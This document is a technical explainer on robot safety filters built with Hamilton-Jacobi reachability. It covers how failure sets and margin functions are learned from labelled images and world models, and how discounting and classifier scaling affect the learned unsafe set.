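# Learning failure sets and safety margins from labels, demonstrations and language

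## What is a failure set, and why does a safety filter need a margin function?

A safety filter is a program that runs between a robot's controller and its motors. It passes the controller's commands through unchanged while the robot can still avoid failure, and substitutes its own command shortly before the robot loses that ability. Much of the mathematics behind such filters comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that starts with a set of forbidden states, called the failure set, and works backwards to find every state from which the robot can no longer avoid them. The filter's designers have to supply the failure set. They can define collisions geometrically, but nobody has a formula for a spilled drink or a toppled stack of dishes, so researchers have begun to learn the set from labelled images, demonstrations or a sentence describing the harm.

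Some failures are easy to recognize but hard to write as a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles from a table without spilling any. A person can tell at once from a photograph whether candy is on the table, but a formula for the same judgement would need the position of every Skittle and the shape of the soft bag, and the camera images do not show the candy inside. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, add other harms that cannot be defined by a fixed distance, such as knocking an object over indirectly, through another object, or setting something heavy on a fragile surface.

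Some definitions are needed here. The state s of a robot is a complete description, at one moment, of the robot and whatever it handles. The failure set F contains the states in which the harm has already happened, so for the bag it contains every state with candy on the table. A margin function ℓ turns that set into numbers. It assigns each state a bounded real number, negative inside the failure set and positive outside:

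F = {s : ℓ(s) < 0}

A yes or no is enough to define F. A filter needs a numerical margin because it compares whole courses of action by finding the one whose lowest margin is highest. A function with only the values +1 and −1 allows that comparison, but a graded one carries more information.

When the failure set consists of obstacles, the margin can be written as a formula. The usual choice is the signed distance, which is the distance from the robot to the obstacle's boundary, with a minus sign if the robot is inside. For several obstacles, the margin is the smallest of their signed distances. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, also clip the result between −L and L to keep it bounded. As a test case, Nakamura and colleagues use a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 metre per second near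 a round obstacle of radius 0.5 metres, centred at the origin. The signed distance is √(x² + y²) − 0.5. They instead use x² + y² − 0.5², which has the same sign as the signed distance at every point and so describes the same failure set.

### Already failed and bound to fail

A robot can have a positive margin now and still be unable to keep it positive. The simulated car can turn at no more than 1.25 radians per second, which at its speed gives a turning circle of radius 0.8 metres. If it is 0.9 metres from the obstacle's centre and pointed straight at it, it has 0.4 metres of clearance. Its sharpest turn follows a circle centred √(0.9² + 0.8²), or about 1.2 metres, from the obstacle's centre. To miss the obstacle, that distance would have to be at least the sum of the two radii, 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 metres, so the car will crash whatever it does. If it faced the other way at the same spot, it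 would have the same margin but be in no danger.

The unsafe set U contains all states from which failure is unavoidable, including those in which it has already happened. Control theorists also call it the backward reachable tube. In the bag example, it includes the state just after the arm has yanked the closed end upwards. The candy is still inside and nothing looks wrong in an image, but slowing down or tilting the bag back can no longer prevent the spill.

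*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between the failure set and the unsafe set with a car in a forest. The failure set is where the trees stand, and it is the same for every vehicle. The unsafe set adds the positions and speeds from which a particular car cannot avoid a tree, so it depends on the car's dynamics. In a race-car example from *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the safe part of the track shrinks inward from the edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

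It is more practical to have people label failures and to compute the unsafe set from those labels. An annotator can recognise a spill in an image, but would need to know how candy slides in a bag and how quickly the arm can react to mark when the spill became unavoidable. In a simulated task by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot lifts a green block from between two red ones, which it may touch and tilt but not topple. In one recorded run, the red blocks lay flat only at step 28, and the failure classifier flagged only that last observation. The unsafe set computed from the classifier already included step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip.

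### The safety value function

The object that separates safe from unsafe states is the safety value function. Write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states that follow when the robot starts at s and acts by a policy π, a rule that picks an action in each state. Then

V(s) = sup over π of inf over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ), with s₀ = s

The infimum is the lowest margin along the robot's trajectory, and the supremum is the highest that any policy can make it. If V(s) is negative, even the best policy leads into the failure set, so the unsafe set is U = {s : V(s) < 0}. The lowest margin from now on cannot exceed the current margin, so V(s) ≤ ℓ(s), and the failure set always lies inside the unsafe set.

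Nobody computes V by trying out all policies. The worst margin from s onward is either the margin at s itself or the worst margin from the next state onward, whichever is smaller, and the robot chooses the action that leads to the best next state. This gives the safety backup, with s′ for the next state:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions of V(s′)}

Applying it repeatedly to all states as an update rule propagates information about a failure backwards, one step per pass, to the states that lead there.

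A chain of four states is small enough to work by hand. All labels in it are correct.

| State | Situation | Possible next states | ℓ | V | V with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bag at rest on the table | A, B | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | bag held gently by its closed end | A, C | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | bag just yanked up, candy sliding inside | D | +1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| D | candy on the table | D | −1 | −1 | −1 |

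The iteration starts with V = ℓ. On the first pass, D stays at min{−1, −1} = −1, and C, whose only successor is D, drops to min{+1, −1} = −1. On the second pass, B's successors A and C have values +1 and −1. The larger is +1, so B stays at min{+1, +1} = +1. A also stays at +1 because the system can remain there. Further passes change nothing. The failure set is {D}, the unsafe set is {C, D}, and a filter only has to prevent the step from B to C.

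### Why learning needs a discount

The chain also shows a defect in the plain backup, which is that wrong values can satisfy its equation. Suppose the calculation had started from −0.5 at A and B and −1 at C and D. The update gives min{+1, max{−0.5, −0.5}} = −0.5 for A and min{+1, max{−0.5, −1}} = −0.5 for B, and it leaves C and D unchanged. These values satisfy the equation, but a filter built on them would treat failure as unavoidable for a bag lying on a table. More generally, Akametalu and colleagues point out that when margins are clipped at −L, any constant below −L also solves the equation.

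A solver that works on a grid of states avoids this by starting from V = ℓ. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) reports that grids become impractical beyond about five continuous state variables, because their size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beyond that, researchers train a neural network by reinforcement learning. The network starts from arbitrary values and learns from its own estimates, so the update has to lead to the right answer from any starting point. A contraction has this property because it always brings two different guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor, so only one function can satisfy it.

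The discounted safety backup has this property. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max over actions of V(s′)}

Taking minima and maxima never widens the gap between two value estimates, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. In the chain with γ = 0.9, the false value of −0.5 at A becomes −0.35 after one pass and is positive after four. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends at the current state and only the current margin counts. In *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (2019), Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues brought this kind of discount from control theory into reinforcement learning and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

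As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted V. For smaller γ, the margin at the current state raises the value. State C gets −0.8 instead of −1, and with γ below one half its value would be positive, so a state that cannot avoid failure would be classified as safe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes some discounted formulations for this reason, arguing that they obtain a contraction by changing what the value means. With a learned margin, the harm from this distortion depends on the size of the margin's outputs as well as their sign.

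### Reaching a target without failing on the way

A robot that never moves is usually safe and always useless. The reach-avoid problem therefore adds a target set and a second margin r, positive inside the target and negative outside. The value of a state is now the best result, over all policies and all arrival times, of the smaller of two numbers: the target margin on arrival and the lowest safety margin up to then. The backup becomes

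V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max{r(s), max over actions of V(s′)}}

The inner maximum lets the robot either count itself as arrived or carry on. The outer minimum cancels the success if the present state is a failure. Hsu and colleagues, who write all this with the opposite signs, discount it in the same manner as before:

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ℓ(s), r(s)} + γ min{ℓ(s), max{r(s), max over actions of V(s′)}}

Here the discount makes the result conservative. The term min{ℓ, r} is what the robot would score if it stopped immediately, which is never better than the true value, so the discounted set of successful states always lies inside the true one. This guarantee holds for exact solutions, but trained networks in the same work still had a false-success rate of 20 per cent on a simulated lunar lander. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value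 Function*, move the discount to min{ℓ, max{r, γV(s′)}} and prove that the sign of the exact solution is then correct for every γ between 0 and 1.

A positive reach-avoid value means that the robot can reach the target without failing on the way, but it doesn't cover what happens afterward. If C were the target in the chain above, the backup would give it the value min{+1, max{+1, −1}} = +1, even though the candy falls out one step later. Designers can prevent this by choosing a target where the robot can stay. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) explains that the robot can then stay in the reach-avoid set from any state in it.

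### A minimum instead of a sum

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a discounted sum of rewards, so high rewards at some steps can offset a low reward at another. Suppose a robot hits something once in a run of twenty steps, with a margin of −1 at that step and +1 at the other nineteen. Without discounting, the margins sum to 18. A careful run that passes close to the obstacle, with a margin of 0.2 at every step, sums to only 4, so the sum ranks the run with the collision higher. The minimum margin ranks the careful run higher, at 0.2 against −1, because good states elsewhere in a run can't raise the minimum.

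A designer can raise the penalty for failure until the careful run has the higher total reward, but the right penalty depends on the length of the task and on every other term in the reward. Hsu and colleagues compared a sum of costs with a reach-avoid objective on a particle that drifts steadily upwards and must steer past obstacles into a target box. Training on the sum produced a reasonable set of successful starting points only when they set the collision penalty well, and the paths still often ran close to the obstacles. In a harder layout with two thin obstacles, the policies trained on the sum failed to steer around them from the central region below, where the reach-avoid policy mostly succeeded. Some of the gap may come from the sum's shorter horizon, since in the first layout it was trained with γ = 0.95 and the reach-avoid objective with γ = 0.9999.

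The block-lifting task supports the same conclusion. Nakamura and colleagues trained a policy whose reward included a penalty for knocking over the red blocks, but it still toppled one in 36 per cent of 50 trials. Adding a safety filter reduced this to 20 per cent and raised the share of trials in which the robot safely lifted the green block from 64 to 80 per cent. They also tried a filter based on an estimated risk of violation. With a risk threshold of 0.1, the robot toppled a block in 28 per cent of trials. With a threshold of 0.05, it toppled one in 22 per cent but failed to finish the task in 70 per cent. The difference between 20 and 28 per cent is only four trials out of 50, which is weak evidence that the first filter is safer. The second filter's sensitivity to its threshold is less likely to be due to chance.

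### From camera images to a working filter

All of this requires a state s and a way to predict the next one. Neither is available for a bag of candy, so a neural network called a world model learns both from recordings of the robot at work. Its encoder compresses camera images and joint readings into a latent state z, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. In the candy experiment, z is a grid of 256 image patches with 384 numbers each. The backup has the same form, but z replaces s, and a failure classifier trained on safe and failed images replaces the hand-written ℓ. The reinforcement learning runs entirely on the model's predictions, so learning V doesn't require any more spills on the real robot.

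The robot does have to spill some beforehand, because a world model cannot predict outcomes missing from its data. Of the 1,300 recordings that Nakamura and colleagues collected with the bag, 150 were deliberate demonstrations of spilling. Gaps in the data also distort the unsafe set. When they trained the simulated car's model on data without right turns, the filter classed every state as unsafe if only a right turn would have avoided the obstacle. The encoder is another limit. If it maps two situations to the same latent state, they get the same value, however different they are. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) starts from this problem. With good data, the loss in performance can be small. From 250 starting positions that were safe in principle, the car steered by images avoided the obstacle in 240, and a version with access to the true state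 did so in 246.

Wang and colleagues divide a safety filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. The sign of the value function V serves as the monitor, and the fallback policy picks the action with the highest value. The simplest intervention scheme is a switch. The world model predicts the next latent state under the task policy's proposed action, and the filter allows that action if V at the predicted state exceeds a small threshold ε. Otherwise, it uses the fallback action. In theory ε can be zero, but for the candy bag it was 0.3 to allow for errors in the learned parts.

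On the real arm, a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled candy in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single piece. A competent policy performed equally well with or without the filter. For bags of plain and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer, the filter failed to prevent a spill.

Switching also has a drawback, because the fallback steers away from danger as hard as it can and ignores the task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, report a switching filter that kept the candy in the bag but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. When they replaced the switch with a scheme that searches for the smallest change that makes the proposed action safe, the share of lifts completed without a spill rose from 38 to 80 per cent. That scheme has to compare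 the values of neighbouring actions, so it needs a margin that changes gradually near the edge of the failure set.

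## How is a binary failure classifier trained from labelled images?

The safety backup needs a margin for every latent state that the world model can predict, but people label images. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore train a failure classifier, a small neural network that takes a latent state as input and outputs one number. The number should be positive if the latent state comes from an image marked safe and negative if it comes from an image marked failed.

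### Recording failures and marking them

Nakamura and colleagues recorded 150 deliberate spills, 150 lifts of the candy bag without a spill, and 1,000 runs in which the arm followed random commands. For the block-lifting task, they used the task policy's attempts and 200 recordings of a person steering the arm, sometimes safely and sometimes unsafely.

The lead author then labelled the candy recordings by hand. Spilled candy stays on the table, so each recording needed only one mark, at the frame where the failure began. Every earlier frame was labelled as safe and every later frame as a failure. Labelling all 1,300 recordings took about 2.5 hours, or roughly seven seconds each. A failure that can end, such as a hand resting on a forbidden object, would need a start and an end mark each time it happened. Because one person did all the labelling, the labels don't show how often two people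 would pick different frames.

People label images with a yes or no because they have no good way to give a distance to failure. An image doesn't show how close a bag is to spilling, and that distance has no obvious unit. A bag at rest and a bag about to tip over therefore get the same label, and the backup has to compute the difference between them from the world model's predictions.

A simulator can label every frame automatically by applying a rule to its internal state. For the car, the rule checks whether the car's centre lies inside the round obstacle. For the blocks, a red block counts as fallen once its angle to the ground is below 1 radian (about 57 degrees). In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a simulated humanoid put an apple in a bowl, and the simulator reported a failure whenever the robot's hand touched the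 bowl.

The robot doesn't have to fail to provide the classifier with examples of failure. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used a rule to separate safe scene arrangements from failed ones, then sampled and rendered equal numbers of each as images. Such rules can be approximate. In one task, two arms carry a rope over a bump, and the label depends on the rope's lowest point, which they estimated from the distance between the grippers. Rendered stills also don't show how a robot reaches a failure, so the world model has to learn that from recordings.

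Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could replace manual labelling, which would depend on how reliably those models recognise failures.

### The hinge loss

Each labelled image goes through the world model's encoder, which turns it into a latent state z. The classifier's weights are then adjusted to minimise

L = (1/N_safe) Σ ReLU(δ − ℓ(z)) + (1/N_fail) Σ ReLU(δ + ℓ(z))

The first sum runs over the N_safe safe images and the second over the N_fail failed ones. ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. This is a hinge loss, which penalises an output unless it is on the correct side of zero by at least δ. With δ = 1, the loss for a safe image is 0 if the classifier outputs 1.5, 0.6 if it outputs 0.4, and 1.5 if it outputs −0.5. For a failed image, the signs of these outputs are reversed.

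The constant δ must be positive. If it were zero, a classifier that output zero for every image would achieve the lowest possible loss without learning anything. The exact size of δ matters less, because doubling δ and every output doubles the loss but changes no signs. δ therefore mainly sets the scale of the classifier's outputs.

Averaging the loss over each class separately prevents failures from having little effect on training because they are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of the images show a failure and δ = 1. A classifier that calls every image safe by outputting +1 has a loss of 2 on each failed image and 0 on the others. Its average loss over all images is only 0.02, but the sum of its two class averages is 2. A classifier that always outputs zero has the same sum, so calling everything safe gives no advantage. Separate averaging also gives each failed image 99 times the weight of a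 safe one, which equally magnifies the effect of any mistake in its label.

The loss does not limit the magnitude of the outputs. One image of spilled candy might get −1.2 and another −40, although the labels mark both simply as failures. Nakamura and colleagues therefore pass the output through the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the sign and squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The two spills become about −0.83 and −1. This also bounds the margin, as the discounted backup requires. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses tanh(0.1ℓ) instead, which flattens the outputs much less. Tabbara and colleagues add a penalty on the classifier's slope between safe and failed examples. The scaling and the penalty both affect how smoothly the margin changes near the edge of the failure set.

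*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) instead uses a loss that trains the classifier to predict the probability that the label is "failure". Unlike the hinge loss, this loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing correct outputs further from the boundary.

### Training the classifier with the world model or after it

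Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier together with the world model for the car and the blocks. For the candy, they used DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on a large collection of photographs, and left it unchanged. They then trained the transition model first and the classifier afterwards.

Training the classifier after the world model is more convenient, because it can use a smaller labelled subset of the recordings and a new definition of failure doesn't require a new world model. Training them together should make the encoder keep the information that the labels depend on. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* gives this reason for letting the hinge loss adjust the whole world model.

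A test in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* gives little support for joint training. A simulated ball had to roll through a U-shaped maze with a block in it, and only the camera images showed where the block was. The labels marked an action as hazardous if the ball hit something during the action or while braking afterwards. The test compared three filters: one used a classifier on an unchanged world model, one used a world model trained jointly on the labels, and one used a separate encoder trained only on the labels. Each filter's threshold let through about 2 per cent of hazardous actions.

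| Where the labels enter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on an unchanged world model | 30% | 39% |
| Joint training with the world model | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 16% | 72% |

Without any filter the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but many of its runs ended in a collision. Joint training changed little because the shared encoder still dropped most of the information about the block. The separate encoder kept that information, but 6 per cent of its runs ended against a wall, compared with 1 per cent or fewer for the other two filters. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, so the results may not apply to a robot arm.

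The classifier's loss can also update the encoder after the world model has been trained. But Tabbara and colleagues point out that the transition model then no longer fits the encoder's new latent states, because it learned to predict the old ones.

### Running the backup in imagination

With the classifier fixed, the learning algorithm encodes a random image from the recordings, tries out actions and uses the transition model to predict the resulting latent states. It scores each state with the classifier and applies the discounted backup with γ = 0.9999. If the world model predicts several possible next states, the backup uses the average of their values.

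Nakamura and colleagues stopped each imagined run of the car after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, because longer predictions drift away from the training data. The value function can still cover a longer horizon, since each update uses its own estimate of the next state's value. The car has only three steering commands, so the algorithm can compare them all. For the arm, whose commands vary continuously, a second network learns to output the safest one.

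The resulting value function covers a single definition of failure. If the robot must also avoid crushing the bag, someone has to label new examples and train the value function again. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by replacing the fixed classifier with a measure of similarity to an example image chosen at run time.

### The car, the blocks and the candy

The car experiment checked the learned value function against a known solution. The car, known as a Dubins car, has a state of only two coordinates and a heading, so a conventional solver can compute V on a grid. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 2,000 trajectories of random steering, each ending after 100 steps or when the car left a square 2 metres wide. The world model received 128 × 128 pixel images and the heading, but not the position. For comparison, they used the same reinforcement learning method to train a second value function on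 the true state and the true margin. They then measured how often each value function had the same sign as the grid solution.

| | From images | From the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, classed as safe | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Safe, classed as unsafe | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe, classed as unsafe | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Unsafe, classed as safe | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |

This is where the paper's headline F1 score of 0.984 comes from. The score evaluates the sign of V for a simulated car, not the failure classifier or the robot arm.

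The block-lifting simulation has no exact solution, so results can be compared only by counting the trials in which a block toppled. Chance alone could produce a drop like the one from 36 to 20 per cent roughly one time in ten.

The other headline figure, 63.6 per cent fewer violations, comes from the experiment in which a real arm lifts a bag of candy. To get a policy that would reliably spill, Nakamura and colleagues sealed the bag from the inside and recorded 100 demonstrations of a person lifting it by the closed end. The training data therefore never showed that this grip spills candy when the bag is open. The filter reduced spills from 11 in 15 lifts to 4 in 15, and chance would produce a difference this large only about 3 per cent of the time. Without the filter, the policy often lost around 85 per cent of the candy, while the worst spill with the filter lost 24 per cent.

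Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter only with red Skittles bags on bare wood. It also kept the candy in the bag when they replayed a recorded spill with green and purple bags, or with a black cloth on the table. They suggest that DINOv2 gives similar latent states to bags that differ only in colour.

### What an F1 score leaves out

An F1 score is calculated for one class of answers. For the class "safe", it combines the fraction of states called safe that really are safe with the fraction of safe states that the monitor recognises. It equals twice the number of correctly recognised safe states, divided by that doubled number plus the number of misclassified states. The figures for the car show that Nakamura and colleagues used "safe" as the class, which gives a higher score than using "unsafe". About 78 per cent of the states are safe, so a monitor that called every state safe and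 never intervened would score 0.88. With "unsafe" as the class, the image-based value function scores about 0.95 instead of 0.984.

The F1 score also gives missed unsafe states and false alarms equal weight. The value function learned from images has a lower F1 score and raises more false alarms than the one learned from the true state, but it misses only about 1.4 per cent of the unsafe states, compared with 5 per cent. It may well be the better choice for a safety filter.

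A correct sign also does not guarantee a good fallback. All ten collisions of the car steered by images began at positions that were safe in principle.

A high F1 score for the failure classifier itself would be even weaker evidence about the unsafe set, because it measures only how well the classifier agrees with the labels on recorded images. The backup applies the classifier to predicted latent states, some of which may not look like any recorded image. It also matters which states the classifier gets wrong. In the four-state chain from the previous section, a classifier that is wrong only about D, the candy on the table, is right about three of the four states. But all four values then become +1, so the unsafe set is empty and the filter never intervenes.

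Seo and colleagues measured both accuracies. For the simulated car, they used 1,000 expert recordings that never entered the true unsafe set and varied the number of random recordings they added. They scored the value function by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. A monitor that always gives the same answer scores 0.50.

| Random recordings added | Failed frames in the data | Classifier accuracy | Balanced accuracy of V |
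|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no failures in the training data, the classifier was still right 82 per cent of the time. The obstacle covers only about a fifth of the square, so labelling everything safe would be nearly as accurate. But the value function V computed from that classifier was no better than a constant answer. As the classifier's accuracy rose from 89 to 96 per cent, V improved from 0.75 to 0.97. Some of that improvement must come from the world model, which also learned from the extra recordings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier.

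In the task with the apple and the bowl, Tabbara and colleagues compared two classifiers built on DINOv2, one using the features of every image patch and the other using a single summary vector. The patch classifier's output correlated more strongly with the true labels (0.77 against 0.45). They then trained a value function on each classifier's output and counted the time steps per episode that the robot spent in failure. Without a filter, there were 4.98. When the value network evaluated proposed actions directly, the patch features led to more failed steps than the summary vector (3.52 against 1.28). When the world model first predicted the next state, the patch features led to fewer (1.86 against 3.64). Tabbara and colleagues think that the patch features are too numerous for the value network to learn from easily, but make the world model's predictions more accurate.

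The block-lifting task supports the same conclusion. The risk-based filter left most trials unfinished at its stricter threshold. It used the same world model and failure classifier as the reachability filter, so the difference in results must come from what each method computed from that model and classifier.

A reachability filter can make a planner less safe. Nath and colleagues built one as a baseline for their own planner and tested it in 35 trials per task. It kept a two-joint arm out of a forbidden range of angles every time, but failed every time in a task where a gripper had to stay below 9 centimetres. In a rope task it was safe in 13 trials, compared with 19 for the same planner without a filter, which Nath and colleagues attribute to a value function that could not distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. Their own planner checks its predicted paths directly with a hinge-loss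 classifier, whose threshold they set on held-out failures. It was safe in 33 of the gripper trials and all 35 of the rope trials. It also allows for errors in the world model's predictions, so these results can't be credited to the classifier alone, but a classifier trained on labelled images was evidently good enough for these tasks. Nath and colleagues were testing the reachability filter as a competing method in a new setting, and its developers might have tuned it better.

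### Failures missing from the recordings

A classifier can flag a failure only if the world model predicts it. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a car drives towards a forbidden region that it never entered in the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place instead of entering the region. The classifier correctly labels that place safe, so the value function learns that driving into the region is harmless.

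Their remedy is to count unfamiliar predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree, beyond the randomness that each of them expects. If u is this disagreement and ε the highest level they accept, the margin becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. The margin is now negative if the classifier reports a failure or if the networks disagree too much. They set ε from held-out recordings, so that it rarely rejects familiar movements.

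In the car experiment with no recorded failures, this raised the balanced accuracy of V from 0.50 to 0.84. With 500 or more random recordings, it made no difference. In a simulated task of pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, the unfiltered policy failed in 41 per cent of 1,000 trials. A filter using only the classifier reduced the failure rate to 30 per cent. Using the combined margin reduced it to 20 per cent, although the share of unfinished trials rose from 1 to 8 per cent.

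The effect was largest when a real robot arm played Jenga, a game of removing blocks from a tower without toppling it. Seo and colleagues had 720 recordings, only 90 of which showed a failure. They replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower still fell in 82 per cent of the replays with the classifier alone, and in 8 per cent with the combined margin. The combined margin doesn't help when the networks agree on a wrong prediction, and Seo and colleagues warn that this can happen even in familiar situations.

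## Does the size of the margin matter, or only its sign?

The exact, undiscounted unsafe set depends only on the sign of the margin. But the size of the margin still changes what the robot does, because learning requires a discount, many filters intervene at a threshold above zero, and some filters compare the values of neighbouring actions.

### Same signs, same unsafe set

Two margin functions for one failure set give the same unsafe set if both stay at least some fixed positive distance c from zero, even if one outputs only +1 or −1 and the other ranges from −5 to 3. Both have the same sign at every state. If the robot can avoid failure from a state s, some policy keeps both margins at c or above forever, so both versions of V(s) are positive. If it cannot, every policy eventually takes both margins to −c or below, so both versions of V(s) are negative.

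The gap around zero matters because V is a supremum. Suppose failure is unavoidable from some state, but successive policies can make it shallower, with lowest margins of −0.1, −0.01, −0.001 and so on. V is then zero at that state, so testing for V < 0 doesn't detect that failure is unavoidable. A model with finitely many states and no margin of exactly zero always has this gap.

### How far back a discounted warning reaches

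The discounted backup mixes the current margin into the value, which breaks this equivalence. Consider a state from which the robot will fail in exactly k steps whatever it does. Let the margin be a at every state on the way and −b at the failure. The failed state has V = −b, and the state one step earlier has V = (1 − γ)a − γb. Each further step back multiplies the gap between V and a by γ, so

V = a − (a + b)γᵏ

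The robot is bound to fail, so V should be negative for every k, but it is negative only when γᵏ > a/(a + b).

Changing the sizes of a and b changes how far back the warning reaches, even when the signs of the margins stay the same. With γ = 0.99 and a = b = 1, the warning reaches 68 steps back, or about 4.5 seconds at the 15 steps per second of the candy experiment. With a = 0.1 and b = 1, it reaches 238 steps, or almost 16 seconds. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, it reaches only 9 steps.

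Only the ratio of b to a matters here, so multiplying every output by the same number changes nothing. Shrinking only the positive outputs lengthens the warning but brings safe states closer to zero. With a = 0.1, a state with no danger ahead has a value of only 0.1, so the value network would raise a false alarm if it underestimated that value by slightly more than 0.1.

A larger γ also lengthens the warning. With γ = 0.9999 and a = b = 1, it reaches 6,931 steps, or nearly eight minutes. But a larger γ slows learning. In the four-state chain, the false starting value at state A turns positive after 4 passes with γ = 0.9, 41 with γ = 0.99 and 4,055 with γ = 0.9999. Designers therefore often start training with a lower γ and raise it gradually.

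*λ-Reachability* avoids this conflict between speed and accuracy by looking many steps ahead in one update. For a fixed policy, each update draws a random number of steps n and takes the worst margin over those steps of a recorded run. The update includes the network's estimate for the final state only with probability δⁿ. Any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction. A separate parameter, λ, sets the average number of steps, which is 100 for λ = 0.99. In tests on simulated and real humanoid robots, *λ-Reachability* reports that this method gave more accurate signs and sizes than one-step updates with a γ that rose from 0.9 to 0.99.

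Akametalu and colleagues keep the discount and raise the threshold instead. If no margin exceeds L and the worst margin always occurs within K steps, every unsafe state has a discounted value of at most L(1 − γᴷ). With L = 1, γ = 0.99 and K = 100, a filter that treats every value up to 0.63 as dangerous flags every unsafe state. If the margin is always +1 or −1, the higher threshold causes no false alarms in theory, because every safe state has a value of exactly 1. A graded margin does cause false alarms, because a car that can pass an obstacle safely with a margin of only 0.5 may have a value below 0.63.

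Graded margins have another weakness under a discount, because the margin at a failure may be only slightly negative. Suppose the margin is −0.05 at the failure and 0.05 one step before it, rising by 0.05 with each earlier step. With γ = 0.99, the warning reaches only 13 steps back, compared with 68 for a margin of +1 or −1. With γ = 0.9999, the graded margin's warning reaches 140 steps back.

A threshold above zero makes the overall scale matter too. Nakamura and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for the candy bag and 0.4 for the blocks. Multiplying all the classifier's squashed outputs by 0.2 would leave the unsafe set unchanged, but no value could then exceed 0.2, so the filter would override every action.

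### Squashing a classifier's output

When the margin comes from a classifier, a and b depend on the training loss, the number of examples and the function that squashes the output into a bounded range, and nobody chooses them directly. Suppose a classifier outputs 5 for typical safe states and −0.5 for a kind of failure that was rare in its training data. The table gives the reach of the warning with γ = 0.99 for several margins based on these two outputs.

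| Margin | Safe state | Failed state | Warning reaches back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output ℓ | 5 | −0.5 | 9 steps |
| tanh(0.1ℓ) | 0.46 | −0.05 | 10 steps |
| Probability of "safe", minus one half | 0.49 | −0.12 | 22 steps |
| tanh(ℓ) | 1.00 | −0.46 | 37 steps |
| Sign of ℓ | 1 | −1 | 68 steps |

Stronger squashing helps here because it shrinks the large positive output more than the small negative one. With γ = 0.9999, each figure would be about a hundred times larger, and the choice of squashing would hardly matter for a task that lasts a few seconds. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* uses tanh(0.1ℓ) with this γ, so the weak squashing probably does little harm to its warnings.

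In a task where an arm tilts a bottle that may contain rice, the same work treats the raw output as a logit, the logarithm of the odds, and converts it into a probability of failure with a standard formula. A filter then compares the highest probability along a predicted movement with a threshold. Nath and colleagues also apply a nonzero threshold directly to classifier scores.

The size of a logit reflects confidence, not closeness to failure. A classifier can label a bag of candy safe with near-total confidence one step before the candy falls out. It may be less confident about a bag lying flat in poor lighting, even though that bag is in no danger.

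### Discounts that preserve the sign

In *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) object that Fisac and colleagues added the discount to the backup without deriving it from an objective for whole trajectories. The version by Akametalu and colleagues has such an objective, but Solanki and colleagues point out that it gives late failures less weight and so can get the unsafe set wrong.

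Solanki and colleagues replace the graded margin with a cost that is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it. The value is the discounted total of this cost over time. Discounting multiplies each cost by a positive number, so it can't change a negative total into zero or a positive one. States that lead to failure therefore have a negative value, and all others have a value of zero. They write out the proof for a controller that tries to enter the set and state that the argument for avoiding it is analogous.

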